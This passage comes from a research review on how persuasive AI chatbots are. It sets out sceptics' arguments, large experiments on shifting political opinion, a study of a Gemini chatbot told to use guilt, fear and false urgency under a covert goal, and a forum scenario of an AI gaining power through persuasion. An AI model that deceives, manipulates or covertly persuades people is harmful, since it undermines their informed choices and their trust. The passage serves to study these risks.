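Chaudhary and Penn show that many of the parts exist, but not that they would control people if assembled. Cicero's opponents had agreed to play a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, while a voter can stop reading. Chaudhary and Penn acknowledge doubts about the psychological targeting that made the consultancy Cambridge Analytica notorious, and about whether simulated people respond like real ones. One model they discuss tended to answer matters of opinion as if only one answer were correct. They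 reply that companies may use such methods anyway because they are cheap. Low cost does make misuse more likely, though it does not make the methods work. As an example of the savings, researchers paid $18.46 to classify 935 political advertisements with a language model, compared with $565.20 in an earlier study without one.

### Why people may be hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he based part of the case on evolution. If listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening, as animals in dark caves may lose their sight. People still listen, so listening must have helped on average, which suggests that people are good at rejecting bad information.

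Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, collect evidence that fits this view. An analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Commercial advertising does little better, since a 1% increase in spending typically raises sales by about 0.1%. People are also good at recognising false news, and their more common mistake is to doubt true news.

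Most of this evidence concerns messages from politicians and companies, whom people have reason to distrust. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI is unlike a salesman because people will usually benefit from believing it, so what matters is whether they notice when it is wrong. Mercier's own theory partly supports this argument, since it holds that people come to trust sources that prove competent and reliable. Simon and Altay expect language models to gain such trust as they become more accurate and more widely used. People's resistance to sources they distrust may therefore reveal little about how they will respond to a system that has given them good advice for years.

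### Old panics, scarce attention and rival persuaders

Fears about new media have often proved exaggerated. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, place the alarm about generative AI in a long series of moral panics. They think such panics arise partly because people believe others are more easily influenced than themselves. Barnes likewise accepts that most past warnings about declining public reasoning were wrong, and asks for stronger evidence this time. But past false alarms do not show that this one is false. Simon, Altay and Mercier also credit journalists and fact-checkers with keeping misinformation rare in wealthy democracies, so people may have prevented some of the harms feared earlier by acting on the warnings.

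Their main argument is that people's attention is limited, and a false article has no effect until someone reads it. Most people get their news from a few familiar outlets, while a small group who already want misinformation read most of it. AI increases the supply of misinformation but not the demand for it. Journalists can use AI too, and people read far more reliable material than misinformation. For AI to make misinformation outweigh reliable news, it would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news.

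This is a good reason not to panic about floods of fake articles, but it applies less well to a chatbot that Ruth opens herself, which already has her attention. Simon and Altay point out that researchers usually pay people to take part in persuasive conversations, and that drawing voters into them would be expensive for a campaign. A company whose chatbot millions of people already use would not have that expense.

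Another doubt is that rival persuaders may cancel each other out. If every party and charity had equally good AI, none would gain much over its opponents. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes researchers who think cheap persuasion could even help small charities and public defenders compete with richer rivals. They also warn that it could instead increase the influence of people who are already powerful.

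Rival persuaders cancel each other out only if they have opposing aims as well as equal tools. Two banks might compete for Ruth's savings with equally persuasive chatbots, but both would urge her to lock her money away. Nobody would profit from a chatbot that told her to leave it where it was. In politics, equally matched persuaders might leave each side with as many supporters as before but make those supporters less willing to listen.

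Some sceptics also doubt that more persuasion would be bad. Simon and Altay cite early evidence that chatbots persuade by offering facts and answering people's specific objections. In one experiment, a chatbot reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in a true one, the CIA's secret MK-Ultra programme. If chatbots persuade mainly through facts, they should persuade best when they are right, and people who talk to them should end up better informed. But models can also cherry-pick facts, and Simon and Altay leave open how closely a model's persuasiveness depends on its accuracy.

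### How much skill would be enough

Some people on the forum LessWrong discuss a more extreme possibility, that an AI system might gain power through persuasion. *Slightly super persuasion will do* reports an objection from the author's friend, who thinks there is "mostly an efficient market for power". On this view, few easy routes to power remain because ambitious people already compete for it, and society notices and resists new tricks. The author replies that Lenin and Napoleon gained enormous power with human abilities. An AI system could support many ambitious people at once, perhaps starting with the heads of AI companies, and concentrate on those who made progress.

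The historical examples are less convincing than they look because they leave out the many people who tried the same thing and failed. The author accepts that luck matters but argues that a patient AI system with many human allies would need less of it.

Others doubt that "hyper-persuasion" of individuals is a serious threat at present, or that persuasive skill can rise far above the human level. A person's response depends on her mood, the setting and chance, and she may resist once she suspects a hostile motive. These difficulties are greatest for a single message sent to millions of people, because it cannot adjust to each reader as a chatbot can.

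### Predictions that can now be checked

In 2021 Barnes expected conversational AI to be well developed within five years and very hard to tell from a real person within ten. This has already happened with written text, and even Simon and Altay accept that readers cannot reliably tell AI's writing from a person's. The commenter's scenario, in which propaganda made with AI would be twice as effective by 2026, is harder to check because doing so requires comparable measurements from 2020 onwards, which the commenter urged researchers to collect.

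The sceptics' predictions about elections held up well. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier predicted that AI would have modest effects at most. Simon and Altay later reviewed the elections of 2024 and concluded that AI had mattered much less than familiar influences such as politicians' own lies. They were judging their own forecast, but the catastrophe that others had predicted did not occur.

Other parts of the 2023 article have aged less well. It dismissed the idea that chatbots might befriend people and then mislead them as "entirely speculative", yet two years later Simon and Altay listed relationships with AI among the main arguments they had to answer. The article also expressed doubt that models could personalise messages well, because they had no direct information about their users, but many chatbots now remember earlier conversations.

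One commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* guessed that AI would surpass people at mathematics long before persuasion, because evolution had shaped the human mind to persuade. Clark reports that by June 2026 AI was already out-persuading elite debaters and professional fundraisers in text conversations. Its advantage over the debaters disappeared when researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, so it probably came from supplying more information. These results support Barnes's expectation that AI would become a powerful persuader, but also the sceptics' claim that people respond to facts and arguments.

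### The questions that divide the two sides

Four questions remain, and the answers would change how worried each side ought to be.

1. **How strong are the effects?** If a conversation moves opinions slightly and the change soon fades, Mercier's account of human resistance survives. Large and lasting changes would support Barnes. Researchers have begun to measure this on a large scale, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* with 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants.
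2. **Does manipulation add anything to argument?** If guilt and false urgency work no better than sound reasons, a company that wants to persuade people has less to gain from unfair methods. If invented facts work as well as true ones, the hope that persuasive AI will leave people better informed is much weaker.
3. **Do models manipulate people without being told to?** Barnes's argument about customer feedback implies that some will. If they rarely do, the danger comes mainly from the people and companies that give models their instructions, and Chaudhary and Penn are right to concentrate on ownership.
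4. **Do the effects survive outside experiments?** A paid participant usually stays until the end of the conversation. At home she can close the window, ask a friend or hear the other side. But she may also return to the same chatbot every day for years, which no short experiment can reproduce.

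## How far conversation with a model changes minds

In experiments, a text conversation of about ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade moves people's political opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale. Most of that change disappears within months. In the largest experiments, personalisation has added little to the effect, though many people expected it to be the main danger. Supplying a large number of facts has added much more.

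### The largest experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues measured these effects in 2025 with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with several statements about a political issue, then discussed the issue with one of 19 models, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Afterwards they rated the statements again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The three experiments covered 707 positions, chosen for political balance. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

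Talking to GPT-4.5 changed people's opinions by about 10.5 points, while reading a 200-word message it had written changed them by 6.9 points. The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to see what made the models more persuasive.

| What changed | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Each tenfold increase in the computing power that went into pre-training | 1.6 |
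| The developer's post-training | GPT-4o from March 2025 against the version from August 2024, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion | Open models with a system that picked their most persuasive replies, against the same models without it | 2.3 |
| Prompt | An instruction to use facts and evidence, against "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | Models with information about the participant, against models without it | 0.4 |

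The estimated effect of model size is most reliable for open models, which anyone can download, because the researchers could give them all the same chat training. Among commercial models, which each company trains in its own way, they found no clear link between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok 3, which are both thought to be considerably larger.

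Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training open models to persuade. Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no measurable difference. The other method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected one. This raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to about 9, as high as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without going through a large company or its safeguards. The method added only 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their alternative replies were too similar.

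The researchers gave the models eight instructions, several based on psychological theories. The instructions included telling stories, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (the long, sympathetic conversations that campaigners hold with voters). Moral reframing and deep canvassing worked worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. People may be better than models at the other techniques, so the result does not show that those techniques fail in general.

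The number of factual claims a model makes also seems to explain much of why some models persuade more than others. The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested, and 75% among commercial models.

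### More claims, more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate as well. They used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by the persuading models, and confirmed on a sample that its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

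Instructing the most persuasive models to use facts made their claims less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one experiment, the figure for GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56%. Newer models were not always more accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about 13 percentage points less accurate than the earlier version, and GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older.

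The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large version of Llama to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also had no additional effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A plausible explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs short of good ones. Imitating successful conversations made the open models more accurate without making them more persuasive, so greater accuracy does not always come with less persuasion.

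The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such a chatbot would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

These figures don't include misleading omissions, which fact-checkers cannot count. David Rand, who worked on these experiments, points out in an article on AIhub that accurate claims can "still mislead by omission". The cherry-picked sales pitch to Ruth, for example, could get a perfect score for accuracy.

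### Voters in three countries

People may hold firmer views about candidates than about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, with chatbots that argued for one of the two main candidates in a national election. E-mc2.gr's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* reports that more than 5,800 people took part in the United States, Canada and Poland, and another 500 discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. According to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, each person in the American presidential experiment exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to stay respectful and factual, and to fit its arguments to the person's political preferences.

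American voters who talked to a chatbot for the candidate they opposed moved about two to four points towards that candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that supporters of Kamala Harris moved further than supporters of Donald Trump, but Brewminate reports the opposite. Brewminate also reports an average shift of ten points in Canada and Poland. Americans may have moved less because they already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris, so a chatbot had less to tell them. Other campaign research, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, has found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about.

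The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, so the effect did not depend on hiding the chatbot's purpose. Vargiu and Nai were more troubled by the models' uneven accuracy, since they sometimes made false claims even when instructed to be truthful. If a model has more useful facts about one side than the other, voters may get worse information from one campaign's chatbot even if nobody planned it.

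### Models against people with a reason to win

A chatbot that moves opinions by ten points is less remarkable if a person can move them as far. Early studies comparing chatbots with human persuaders gave conflicting results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the conflict to differences in context. The comparisons were also weakened because the human persuaders often had little incentive to try.

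*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; Philipp Schoenegger was originally listed as first author) reports an experiment on persuasion with money at stake. Some participants took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned more for correct ones. Others tried by text to steer them towards the right or the wrong answer, and earned a bonus when they succeeded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer a separate group of quiz takers in the same way.

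Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. Those who worked alone got 70% of the answers right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, the score was 82% with Claude and 78% with a person. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, it was 55% with Claude and 62% with a person. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive than people overall, but it was better at promoting wrong answers.

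Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly a point with each question, mainly because people became less willing to follow it towards wrong answers. People who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards. This suggests that people learn to discount an unreliable chatbot. But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, on questions where people often had some knowledge of their own. A chatbot that was usually right and only occasionally misled them would give people much less reason to become suspicious.

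### Newer models and expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave human persuaders a better chance. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they tested six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against people with different kinds of skill. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with either an AI or a person and did not know which. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

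| Persuaders | Preparation and reward | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None; £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice; £140 an hour | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in an online persuasion tournament | Three hours' practice; prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of topics and eight hours' paid research; prizes of up to £1,000 | 8.3 |
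| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a tool based on the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | An instruction to supply information | About 13 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments, which did not include the canvassers, did better than the AI average. Among participants who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. The 13-point figure does not necessarily mean that models have become more persuasive since the 2025 experiments, because the debaters had chosen the topics they thought easiest to argue.

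As Clark reported, the AI lost its advantage over the debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Its messages fell from nearly 300 words to about 50, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell most, while their ratings of its warmth fell less. This is better evidence for the importance of facts than the earlier correlations, because the researchers changed the AI's output directly. But they cut the length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

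Liu and colleagues had suggested instead that models persuade by sounding certain. They noticed that Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than people did, and that using them was linked with successful persuasion. In the newer experiments, the AI used such words less than its human rivals and was still more persuasive. Sounding certain may help in a quiz, where there is a correct answer, but it does not explain the AI's advantage on policies.

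In the most worrying result from the newer experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that people felt they had learned as much from the false ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less, so whether people came away better informed depended mostly on which model they talked to.

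The same researchers tested whether AI could change what people do as well as what they say. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. People gave about 21p more than the control group after talking to the AI, and 7p more after talking to a canvasser. The sums were small, so the result may not apply to a large donation or a vote.

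Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising in two experiments with 19,145 people. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that American states charge residents. Conversations with four models raised it by 20.3 points on average. Claude was the most persuasive model and Grok the least. The conversations took longer than the video, typically running to seven exchanges and about 600 words from the model. The comparison therefore shows that a conversation can be more persuasive than a short video, but not that it is more persuasive per minute.

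Chen and colleagues also used the instruction to supply facts, which had worked best in 2025. It made no difference overall, but it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. They do not establish why. Perhaps some newer models offer plenty of facts without being asked, so the instruction adds little, but that would not explain why GPT-4.1 became less persuasive.

All these conversations took place in writing, where a model's speed gives it the greatest advantage. There is less evidence on speech. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations with a model changed people's opinions even when it was not told to persuade them, but the experiment did not compare the model with a person.

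### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same abilities can help people. The best-known example is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to name a conspiracy theory they believed. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then tried to change their minds. The theories ranged from faked moon landings to plots involving vaccines. Belief fell after the conversations and was still lower than before two months later.

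Costello and colleagues attribute this partly to the wide range of text a model was trained on. As Jones and Bergen explain, conspiracy believers often hold unusual versions of a theory and rely on details that a friend or relative has never heard of. The friend cannot answer them on the spot, but a model probably can. This explanation fits the later evidence that models persuade by producing relevant facts quickly. It also suggests why giving everyone the same rebuttal might work less well.

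Other researchers have since tried using chatbots to change related beliefs, including vaccine hesitancy and climate change denial. In work that Liu and colleagues cite, a model reduced conspiracy beliefs just by getting people to think about how uncertain they were. These studies extend the original result more than they repeat it, since they test different beliefs or use different methods.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) reports that models can convince people of conspiracy theories as well as weaken their belief in them. The original chatbot's success therefore depended on what its designers told it to argue, and is not evidence that conversation with an AI naturally leads people towards the truth.

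### The dispute over personalisation

Researchers disagree about whether a model becomes more persuasive when it has information about the person it is addressing. Matz, Teeny and colleagues argued that it does in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), using models from the GPT-3 family to write messages suited to readers' psychological profiles. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about conversations in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, where the model could use personal data about the people it debated. They argue that language models remove two obstacles to personalisation: profiling people and writing to each of them separately took too much work, and an advertisement could not hold a conversation.

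Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring messages to the participant added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. They tried three methods, none of which added more than one point. The simplest was to put a participant's initial rating, and their reasons for it, into the model's prompt. The other two trained the chatbot or the reward model on such information and nine further details, such as age, gender and party. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

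Several differences in design could explain this conflict, including how much the model can learn about a person without a profile. When a model writes a single message, a profile gives it information about the reader that it would otherwise lack. In a conversation, people explain their views as they go, so a profile may add little. This could account for the results of Matz and colleagues, but not for those of Salvi and colleagues, who also studied conversations.

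The size of the experiments may matter more. A small experiment can detect only a large effect, so clear results from small experiments tend to overstate the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues had tens of thousands of participants, so they could estimate the gain from personalisation at between 0.2 and 0.6 points. Size may also explain why Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation over a generic message, while the much larger experiments found one of about three points.

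The studies also measured different things. Matz and colleagues used psychological profiles, which may reveal more about how to approach someone than age and party do. Salvi and colleagues examined how likely people were to agree more strongly after a debate, while Hackenburg and colleagues averaged the change on a 100-point scale. If many people each moved a little, the likelihood of agreeing more strongly could show a large effect while the average change showed a small one.

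The dispute turns on how much people differ in what persuades them. Personalisation helps only if an argument that moves one person leaves another unmoved. The large experiments suggest that, on British political issues, roughly the same facts work on nearly everyone, so a model gains little by choosing among them. They do not show what a company could do with years of someone's private conversations, which contain far more than a rating and nine personal details. Even a gain of half a point could matter to a campaign that reached millions of people in a close election.

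### How long the change lasts

Most experiments measure opinions a few minutes after the conversation, when any effect is likely to be strongest. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36–42% of the original change remained. According to Science News, the effect in the American part of Lin and colleagues' experiment was weaker after a month but still measurable.

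In the longest follow-up so far, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had talked about policy with an AI or a human persuader five to ten months earlier, and 2,782 of them responded. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the separate experiment on donations, about four and a half months later, people who had talked to the AI were no more generous than people who had not.

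These results count against the common suspicion that participants in such experiments give the answers they think the researchers want, because politeness towards a researcher would hardly affect an opinion given months later. But the results also show that one conversation has little influence compared with everything else that happens to a person in half a year. The researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would renew the effect or build on it.

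### What a rating before and after can miss

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that experiments of this kind define persuasion too narrowly. They accept that randomised trials are needed to establish cause and effect, but object that a trial treats the chatbot as a uniform intervention, even though conversations differ and so do people's ideas of what they are talking to. People may take the same reply as expert opinion or as a company's script.

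They support this with transcripts of participants who resisted the chatbot in the conspiracy experiment. Some resisted by attributing human failings to it. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one wrote. Another thought the AI believed whatever anyone told it. Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism. In El-Sayed and colleagues' account, a chatbot is more persuasive when people attribute human traits to it, but these participants used such traits as a reason to dismiss it.

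*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct mistaken beliefs about economics. It was less persuasive with people who had been led to see it as politically biased. But knowing that a message comes from AI seems to make little difference. Research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

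The criticism does not overturn the measured effects, because the averages already include people who resisted. But those averages can hide people whose views hardened. This especially worries Wardle and colleagues, because a chatbot meant to correct false beliefs could strengthen them in the people who hold them most firmly. Transcripts can show why someone resisted, but measuring how often a chatbot strengthens beliefs requires comparison with a control group.

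### What this means for the warnings and the doubts

The new experiments conflict less with the doubters' evidence from real campaigns than the figures suggest. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, a short campaign video raised support for a policy by 13.5 points, yet the field experiments that Simon and Altay cite found no average effect on votes. Policy support and votes are different measures, but the contrast suggests that surveys taken straight after a message greatly overstate its effect on an election. If that is also true of chatbots, one that is one and a half times as persuasive as an advertisement may still have little effect on an election.

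Attention is also still scarce, as Simon and Altay argued. Paid participants in the 2026 experiments on policy typically spent 14 minutes reading and answering, but few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that long.

The evidence gives less support to Mercier's claim that people are good at rejecting bad information. In the quiz, people rejected most of the wrong answers that Claude promoted and grew warier as it made more mistakes, but they had some knowledge of their own to rely on. Faced with dozens of claims about a policy in a few minutes, people could hardly tell the true ones from the false. Whether a persuasive AI would leave people better informed, as the doubters hope, therefore depends on the companies that train and instruct the models, because the audience cannot be expected to check the claims.

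The results confirm the warning from Barnes and others that AI can out-argue skilled people, at least in writing, but not the more alarming prediction about companions and assistants that people trust for years. Those would influence people through attachment and habit, while the experiments have mostly measured the effect of facts from a stranger. One conversation has little effect after six months, but these experiments did not test the effect of daily conversation with the same chatbot.

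## Whether manipulative tactics work better than argument

Most experiments on persuasion by AI measure how much the AI influenced people, without separating the effects of guilt and false urgency from those of sound reasons. Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate them by instructing a model to use manipulative tactics. More than three times as many of its replies then contained one, but in nine of twelve comparisons the instructed model had no clearly greater effect than the same model with only a hidden goal. Results from other experiments are mostly similar, except that lying seems to help a chatbot argue for something false.

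### Two chatbots and a set of cards

The nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, with 10,101 participants. About a third of the participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro whose system prompt gave it a covert goal and a list of manipulative cues to use. Another third talked to the same model, which again had a covert goal but was given no list of cues and was told not to deceive people or invent information. The rest turned over cards with one-sided arguments. Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges.

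The policies differed by country. Americans might discuss whether people should have to work to keep Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, while Indians might discuss replacing farm subsidies with a cash payment. In the health experiments, people chose between two invented supplements. For example, one sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes for most users but left 30% of them groggy the next morning, while the other took up to 90 minutes but had few side effects.

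Akbulut and colleagues measured belief on a 100-point scale and counted changes in two ways. If people began neutral or on the chatbot's side, their belief counted as stronger when it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. If they began on the other side, their belief counted as changed only if it crossed the midpoint. These thresholds exclude trivial shifts, but they also exclude a move from 10 to 45.

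Participants then had chances to act. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and give part of a bonus, $3 in the American version, to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a further $1 on their chosen investments. In the health experiments, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants did not learn until the end that the researchers had invented the campaign groups and the investments.

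### Counting the cues

The researchers chose eight cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' list after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics.

| Cue | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel that they have acted badly, or will if they do nothing |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a real danger or inventing one |
| Othering and maligning | Setting up an out-group and blaming it unfairly |
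| Doubt in environment | Undermining confidence in the people and institutions that inform someone |
| Doubt in perception | Making someone distrust their own memory or judgment |
| False promises | Offering a reward that is very unlikely to arrive |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow a group's norms |
| False urgency or scarcity | Inventing a deadline or a shortage |

Another language model judged whether each reply in the policy experiments contained a manipulative cue. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the chatbot given only a goal. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common. When Gemini talked to simulated participants instead, the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%. When it was asked only to help the simulated person decide, the rate was 1.9%.

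These percentages are rough. The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it matched human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set made up largely of borderline replies. People also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and slightly below 0 with laypeople. Still, the same judge rated both chatbots, so the gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is too large to come from careless judging alone.

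### What people believed and did

The table shows the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the researchers' counts. For the two chatbots, it also shows the odds ratio relative to the cards, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Instructed to manipulate | Clear difference between chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55%; 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 56%; 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | No |
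| Policy: belief reversed | 31% | 46%; 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 49%; 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | No |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 34% | 39%; 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 40%; 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | No |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15%; 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 15%; 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | No |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42%; 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 49%; 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | Yes |
| Finance: preference reversed | 35% | 62%; 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 65%; 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | No |
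| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19%; 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 20%; 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | No |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60%; 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 62%; 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | No |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50%; 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 59%; 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | Yes |
| Health: preference reversed | 46% | 41%; 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 55%; 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | Yes |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21%; 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 21%; 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | No |
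| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10%; 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 11%; 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | No |

By these odds ratios, the chatbots had the most influence in finance and the least in health, but the ratios depend as much on the cards as on the chatbots. The manipulative chatbot strengthened people's existing preferences less often in finance (49%) than in policy (56%) or health (59%). Its odds ratio is still highest in finance because the finance cards strengthened hardly anyone's preference. The health cards, by contrast, were reviews by other users, which people may have found more convincing than analysts' opinions.

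Akbulut and colleagues also suspect that Gemini's built-in caution about medical topics made it stick closely to its instructions. Participants in the health experiments found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful than participants in the other two did.

### The fairer comparison

A chatbot differs from a card in many ways unrelated to manipulation. It answers questions, can supply more facts, and keeps people's attention for longer. Both chatbot groups talked with the same model, so comparing them is the better test of what manipulation adds.

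On policy, the only subject where the researchers counted cues, none of the four outcomes differed clearly between the chatbots. In the other subjects, three of the eight outcomes differed clearly, and in all three the chatbot instructed to manipulate was more effective. The largest gap was in health, where it reversed 55% of preferences, compared with 41% for the chatbot given only a goal.

The cues may not explain all of that gap, because the health chatbots also differed in other ways. People rated the manipulative one as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, against 2.8), more helpful and less repetitive. Its longer instructions may have made it more engaging to talk to. The goal-only chatbot was banned from deceiving people, so the manipulative one's freedom to invent facts might also explain some of the difference.

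The nine unclear results do not rule out an effect of the cues either. The manipulative chatbot did better on all twelve outcomes, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point. This pattern fits a small advantage, but many of the outcomes come from the same people, so they are not twelve independent confirmations. For reversed beliefs about policy, the counts are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about three points to an advantage of about nine.

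The contrast between the chatbots was also weaker than their instructions suggest. If cues were spread evenly over conversations of five replies, about 84% of people in one group and 37% in the other would have met at least one. Both chatbots also argued for one side and hid the fact, so the experiment tests whether adding tactics to a hidden agenda makes it more effective. It does not compare manipulation with open, balanced argument.

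### Fear, guilt and blame

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether particular cues in a conversation were associated with changes in belief or action. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief and less action. Othering and maligning, and casting doubt on a person's sources of information, were associated with more change in belief. The researchers revised these results after finding a data-filtering error in their first version.

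The finding about guilt is surprising because earlier research suggested that guilt makes people comply. But a chatbot may use guilt when someone is already resisting, and that resistance could explain both the guilt and the lack of change. Similarly, it may blame out-groups more often when discussing certain policies, and people may be easier to persuade about those policies for other reasons. The researchers also tested many pairs of cues and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about one test in twenty will look significant by chance even when there is no effect. To find out whether fear backfires, researchers would have to assign it at random, so that similar conversations differed only in that cue.

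### Differences between countries

Results in India usually differed from those in the US and the UK. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a clear difference, while the US and the UK differed from each other on five of twelve outcomes. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or payment on policy and health, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. Americans were more likely than the British to strengthen their beliefs about policy and to donate.

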